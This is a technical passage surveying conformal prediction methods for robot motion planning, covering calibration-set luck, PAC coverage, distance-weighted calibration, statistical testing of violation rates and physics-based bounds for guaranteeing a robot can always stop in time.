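The derivation of L_U assumes a convex planning problem with a unique solution, but collision avoidance often isn't convex. A robot that passes a group on the left with a radius of 0.60 metres might switch to the right at 0.61. Its inputs would then jump, and no finite L_U would exist. Bisection doesn't need L_U, but it still has to add β times the full size of the jump.

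If β is too low, the radius is too small by at most the error in β times the change in policy. If the operator in the hall assumes κ = 0.2 instead of 0.5, for example, the rule gives a radius of 0.58 metres where 0.71 is needed. Coverage could then fall a long way, because many people may end up outside their discs, though only by about 13 centimetres. An operator can limit the shortfall by making smaller changes to the policy or by adding a fixed safety distance.

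The 2026 paper applies the same update to barrier-function controllers, but adjusts the margin for model error instead of the radius. In its maze experiment, a simulated robot passed 17 round obstacles in runs of 12 seconds. The allowance was 10%, and each of the 20 rounds had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs.

| Margin | Runs with model error within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| From the first calibration only | 66.8% | 100% |
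| Recalibrated each round, no correction | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with κ = 0.3 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the corrected margin reached the 90% target. Most of its excess coverage probably comes from the confidence requirement, which makes q the third largest of the 200 errors. That value would cover about 98.5% of runs even without an allowance for a change in policy. The correction made no difference to safety in this maze, where misses never led to a violation even with the uncorrected margin (last column). Calibrating once also worked well in a pendulum experiment.

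As in the planning paper, the theoretical β grows quickly with the length of the run, and here the growth is exponential. An operator would therefore have to justify a value as low as 0.3 in some other way. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit for β from the calibration data. If that estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, the overall confidence drops from 95% to 90%.

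### Weighting calibration data by closeness

A robot's policy also determines which states it visits, and a learned model of its motion may be less accurate in unfamiliar ones. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) therefore calibrates by location instead of by policy. It assumes that the true motion is a fixed function of state and input, so the model's error at a given state and input is the same under every policy. A new policy changes only which states and inputs the robot encounters.

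Each calibration example records a single movement's starting state, input and result. For every planned step, an example at distance d from the planned state and input gets the weight ρ^d, where ρ is at most 1. The planned step itself gets a weight of 1 and an infinite score, which has the same role as the "+1" in the ordinary formula. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. MPC then plans with a tube around the planned path, wide enough to contain the effects of all errors up to that quantile.

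The guarantee assumes that the distribution of scores changes gradually, with a total variation distance of at most ε per unit of distance. The probability that the model error at step k falls outside its region is then at most

δ_k + 2ε(D_k + M_k),

where δ_k is the allowance for that step, D_k is the weighted average distance to the calibration examples, and M_k is the greatest width of the tube. The term after δ_k is the lost coverage. Lowering ρ reduces it by concentrating the weight on nearby examples, but it also gives more weight to the infinite score. In the experiments, δ_k was 0.1/15 for each of the 15 planned steps, so a finite region requires nearby examples with original weights adding up to at least 149.

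The failure probabilities add up over the steps, as they do when an operator divides the allowance. If ε is 0.01 and D_k + M_k is 0.5, each step loses one percentage point of coverage, and the upper bound on a 15-step plan's failure probability rises from 10% to 25%. With replanning, only the first step of each plan counts, but every new plan adds 1.67 points, so the bound reaches 100% after 60 plans.

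Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to cross a region without training data, where they had also changed its steering and acceleration. In ten runs, MPC without margins failed twice, a version with regions of the same size everywhere failed once, and the full method never failed. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. With a simulated quadcopter, the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and MPC without margins in four.

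In another test outside the training region, the model errors fell outside their regions at first, so the protection was missing when the car had the least information about its surroundings. The errors came back inside as the car added its own observations to the calibration set. The paper acknowledges that adding these observations can break the independence that the theorem requires between the calibration data and the states the robot visits. The planner weakens this independence even without new observations, because it uses the calibration data to choose its path, as the grid planner of Liang and colleagues does.

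Where data are plentiful, an operator can estimate ε by comparing the scores at pairs of nearby places. But the method is most useful outside those areas, where the estimate is an extrapolation. Data from the familiar regions can't show how the car's steering changes between them. If the true value is ε′, the failure rate at each step can exceed the stated rate by up to 2(ε′ − ε)(D_k + M_k), and this excess also adds up over the episode. At the edge of a patch of ice, the error distribution may change completely within a few centimetres. Covering such a jump requires an ε so large that the bound no longer guarantees anything.

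## From one episode to many

Trajectory-level coverage averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have recorded, but the operator records only one, computes the discs from it and then runs the robot every day. An unlucky set affects every later crossing. Even with a good set, the chance of at least one miss grows with each crossing.

### The luck of the calibration set

Suppose the operator has 399 recorded crossings with one score each, and a failure allowance of δ = 0.05 per episode. The threshold C is the 380th smallest score. Once the operator has computed C, the share of all future crossings with a score of at most C is fixed. This share is the true coverage of the discs, and it may differ from 95%.

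If the crossings are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the true coverage follows a Beta(380, 20) distribution across calibration sets. This is because, for each calibration crossing, the share of all possible crossings with a lower score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the forecaster, and the true coverage is the 380th smallest of these 399 shares. In general, using the k-th smallest of n scores gives a true coverage with distribution Beta(k, n+1−k).

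Beta(380, 20) has a mean of 380/400 = 0.95 and a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05/401), or about 0.011. About 47% of calibration sets give less than 95% coverage, and one in twenty gives less than 93.1%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar figure, with 48% of calibration sets exceeding a 10% miss allowance when each set has 500 examples. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, according to a theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

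More calibration data narrows the spread, as Cleaveland and colleagues point out, but slowly. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) tabulates the sizes needed. For a 95% target, the operator needs 1,806 trajectories to have a 95% chance that coverage falls within one percentage point of the target, and 7,278 to have the same chance that it falls within half a point.

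### Choosing a stricter threshold

The operator can also guard against an unlucky set by using a higher score as the threshold. C is too small if it lies below the true 95th percentile of the scores. For the k-th smallest score, this happens only if at most n − k of the recorded crossings came from the worst 5% of all crossings. The operator therefore picks the smallest k for which

P(Binomial(n, δ) ≤ n − k) ≤ η,

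where η is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With n = 399 and both δ and η at 5%, the answer is k = 387. About 20 of the 399 crossings should come from the worst 5%, and the chance of getting 12 or fewer is 3.6%. The operator can then be at least 95% confident that the discs cover at least 95% of future crossings. Average coverage rises to 387/400, or 96.75%.

This kind of guarantee is called training-conditional, sample-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct") coverage. Vladimir Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that split conformal prediction provides it with no change except to the choice of level. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) restates its guarantee for a robot's whole mission in this form, for one fixed calibration set. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal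 Prediction*, derives a closed-form correction that avoids the binomial calculation but is more conservative. In the example, it gives the 395th score.

The minimum amount of data also rises. Even the largest score is too small if none of the n crossings came from the worst 5%. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59, whereas 19 crossings suffice for coverage on average. If the operator splits δ over 20 steps instead of using one score per crossing, there are 20 thresholds, and the allowed chance that at least one comes from an unlucky draw must also be split among them.

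### A hundred crossings, or a thousand

If each crossing independently has a 95% chance of no miss, the chance of 100 crossings without a miss is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If all 100 crossings share one calibration set of 399, Marques's formula gives about 1.0%, which is slightly higher because an unusually good set lowers the risk of a miss on every crossing. Over 1,000 crossings, the expected number with a miss is about 50, but it varies with the calibration set, from 33 to 69 for the middle 90% of sets.

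Now suppose the operator will accept a 1% chance of any miss in 1,000 crossings. If we add up the failure probabilities, as for the steps of an episode, each crossing can have at most a 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001 chance of a miss. The condition n ≥ (1−δ)/δ then requires at least 99,999 calibration trajectories. A robot that crosses the hall every five minutes, day and night, would take nearly a year to record them.

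Adding the risks accounts for little of this requirement. If C is the largest of n scores, the next m crossings have no miss exactly when the highest of all n + m scores is among the first n, which has probability n/(n+m). For m = 1,000, keeping the risk of any miss at 1% still takes n = 99,000. It takes about 300,000 scores to be 95% confident that the calibration set actually drawn keeps the risk per crossing within the 0.00001 allowance.

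The discs also grow as the allowance shrinks. If the scores have the tails of a two-dimensional bell curve, cutting the allowance from 0.05 to 0.00001 roughly doubles the radius. If the probability of an error falls only as the inverse square of its size, the radius grows by a factor of 71. The guarantee also becomes very sensitive to changes in conditions, since a total variation shift of 0.00001 would use up the entire allowance.

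### Testing the finished system

The operator could instead skip the regions, run the finished robot and count the crossings with a violation. If the true violation rate were 5% or more, the probability of 59 independent crossings without a violation would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 such crossings give 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The calculation is the same as for the smallest calibration set with 95% confidence, with "no violation" in place of "not among the worst 5% of forecasts".

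When some crossings contain violations, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify learned control policies and warns against the usual normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are rare. After 59 runs without a violation, that approximation puts the upper limit at zero. Clopper–Pearson requires independent episodes from the conditions of interest, but no assumptions about the forecaster or the planner.

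Few methods are better than this test for judging a finished system. It counts violations, so a miss that causes no violation doesn't matter. It also includes the effects of braking errors, steps where the planner found no path, and people's reactions to the robot. A conformal guarantee covers each of these only if its proof deals with it separately.

Several papers have nevertheless used conformal prediction for the verdict itself. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this is a mistake. Suppose the score is 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one. The prediction region for the next episode is then either "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second is always correct. A method can therefore reach its stated confidence by answering "safe or unsafe" often enough, however dangerous the system is.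 Coppola and Mazo also criticise a paper by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal for choosing the conformal level after seeing the calibration data, when the theorem requires the level to be fixed in advance.

The theorem bounds coverage and doesn't estimate a violation rate, but an operator who fixes the level beforehand can use it to construct a valid test. With 59 episodes and the largest score as the threshold, the region is "safe" only if no episode had a violation. For a system with a violation rate of 5% or more, that happens at most 4.8% of the time. This test is equivalent to testing the violation rate directly.

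Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) measured how much looser a conformal bound becomes when the level is chosen after counting, in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. They made the conformal guarantee hold for every possible count at once by dividing the accepted chance of error among the counts. They used it to bound how often a simulated oscillator would end up outside a predicted set of states, and compared the result with direct testing. With 1,500 fresh samples, the average bound was 2.8% for the conformal method and 2.3% for direct testing.

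Conformal regions provide more information than the test while a system is still being developed. If six of 59 crossings contain a violation, the operator learns from the test that the robot is unsafe, but not how much more distance it should keep. Calibration gives that distance in metres. Dietrich and colleagues similarly find conformal prediction useful for repairing a poor prediction set, but prefer direct testing when the aim is a tight bound on the set's error.

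Regions also still apply when the controller changes if people don't react to the robot, so the operator can change the route or speed without recording more crossings. The direct test would need another 59 crossings after each change. Recording crossings without the robot puts nobody at risk. A sensible plan is to set the margins with conformal regions, freeze the controller and then test it on new crossings.

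With either method, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one crossing in 100,000 has a violation takes about 300,000 test crossings without a violation. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) similarly concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to show how reliably they avoid injuries and deaths.

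The confidence level also depends on fixing the number of test crossings in advance. One violation in 93 crossings also gives an upper limit just below 5%, so an operator who sees one violation in the first 59 may be tempted to run another 34. This gives a system with a true violation rate of 5% a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing to 7.5%.

### Guarantees for a growing calibration set

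The same problem affects calibration if the operator adds every finished crossing to the calibration set, recomputes the discs and stops collecting data once they look small enough. The usual guarantee applies to a sample size fixed beforehand, and the discs may look small only by luck.

Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, construct regions that remain valid under any stopping rule. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the worst region in the whole sequence:

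E[smallest true coverage of any region, over all sample sizes] ≥ 1 − δ.

The expectation is over repeated data streams. The new method takes its threshold from a more conservative quantile at every sample size. In a simulation with a 90% target and 100,000 observations per stream, the smallest coverage averaged 89.0% for the new method and 83.8% for split conformal prediction.

Hultberg and colleagues control the whole sequence with high probability instead of on average. Let π_n be the probability that the region built from the first n crossings misses in a new crossing, given those n crossings. Their guarantee is

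P(π_n ≤ δ for every n) ≥ 1 − η.

With a correction designed for one sample size, the miss probability almost surely rises above δ infinitely often as the calibration set grows. The extra margin needed to prevent this shrinks roughly as √(log log n / n), and it provably can't shrink faster.

The table compares the three guarantees, with δ and η both set to 5%. The last row uses Hultberg and colleagues' formula.

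| Guarantee | Smallest n for a finite region | Score to use when n = 399 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage on average over calibration sets | 19 | 380th |
| 95% coverage for the set drawn, with 95% confidence | 59 | 387th |
| 95% coverage at every sample size, with 95% confidence | 138 | 394th |

None of these guarantees rules out misses. "For every n" refers to the regions' miss probabilities, which can all stay at or below 5% while misses keep happening. If the robot uses the latest region in each of 1,000 crossings and each has a 5% miss probability, about 50 crossings will contain a miss. The operator gains the freedom to recalibrate and stop at any time.

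Both papers assume independent draws from one distribution. Hultberg and colleagues also allow new crossings to follow a different distribution from the calibration crossings, but the operator must know the exact ratio between the two distributions, and operators rarely do. Recalibration must also leave people's behaviour unchanged.

Without such assumptions, no method can control the miss probability of every bounded region, for the same reason that ACI cannot guarantee coverage at the next step. The method in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* instead controls the running average of the miss probabilities. With high probability, this average stays at or below the target at all times simultaneously, for any kind of shift.

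A shift could make the next miss certain, so the method issues a bounded region only when the average miss rate would stay within the target even if that region missed. With a 5% target, a single miss in the first 19 predictions would exceed the limit, so all 19 regions must be unbounded. If each prediction covers a whole crossing, the robot has to stand still for at least the first 19 crossings. Even after that, a single crossing can have a miss probability close to 1.

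### What "never" requires

More data cannot guarantee that a miss will never occur. Even if the robot always uses the largest error recorded so far, the probability of no miss in the next m crossings is only n/(n+m), where n is the number of recordings. With 399 recordings, that is 29% for the next 1,000 crossings, and it falls towards zero as m grows. If the scores are independent and continuous, an error larger than all previous ones always occurs eventually.

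*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a related limitation. A conformal set contains a future trajectory with the chosen probability, but it need not approximate the full set of states the system can reach. The states it leaves out may be rare and far outside it.

A claim of "never" therefore needs a bound that no error can exceed, and physics provides some. Suppose the robot knows everyone's current position and velocity and forecasts that they will walk on in a straight line at the same speed. If nobody can accelerate by more than a = 3 metres per second squared, then after h seconds each person is at most

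a·h²/2

from the forecast position. For a forecast 0.125 seconds ahead, this is 2.3 centimetres. For 2.5 seconds it is 9.4 metres, which may be most of the hall. A limit on walking speed would reduce the second figure somewhat.

The closed-loop theorem of Lindemann and colleagues needs only the one-step radius of 2.3 centimetres, but it assumes that the planner finds an acceptable move at every step. To guarantee that the robot never fails, the operator has to prove that this assumption holds for all time. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some control policy can avoid failure indefinitely. The robot must start in this set and never leave it.

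One simple way to do so is to move only when the robot could still brake to a halt without coming too close to anyone. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in half a second. In that time people can stray up to 0.375 metres from their forecast positions, so under the half-metre rule the distance the robot must keep from those positions rises to 0.875 metres by the time it stops. At 2 metres per second, stopping takes one second, the possible error rises to 1.5 metres and the required distance to 2 metres. This caution therefore mostly means moving more slowly, because the error bound grows with the square of the stopping time.

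Even this doesn't ensure that the robot is never within half a metre of a person, since anyone can walk up to a stopped robot. The operator can instead prove that the robot never moves while someone is that close. This guarantee covers only people whom the robot can see and measure accurately. Someone who steps out from behind a pillar, or enters on a skateboard, may break the assumptions. The operator can't prove an assumed limit on acceleration from recordings, though a recording of someone exceeding it would refute it.

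The operator can combine the two kinds of bound by using the conformal discs to choose the route and using the acceleration limit to check that the robot can always stop in time. A miss may then force the robot to brake, but the proof that it stops in time doesn't depend on the discs.
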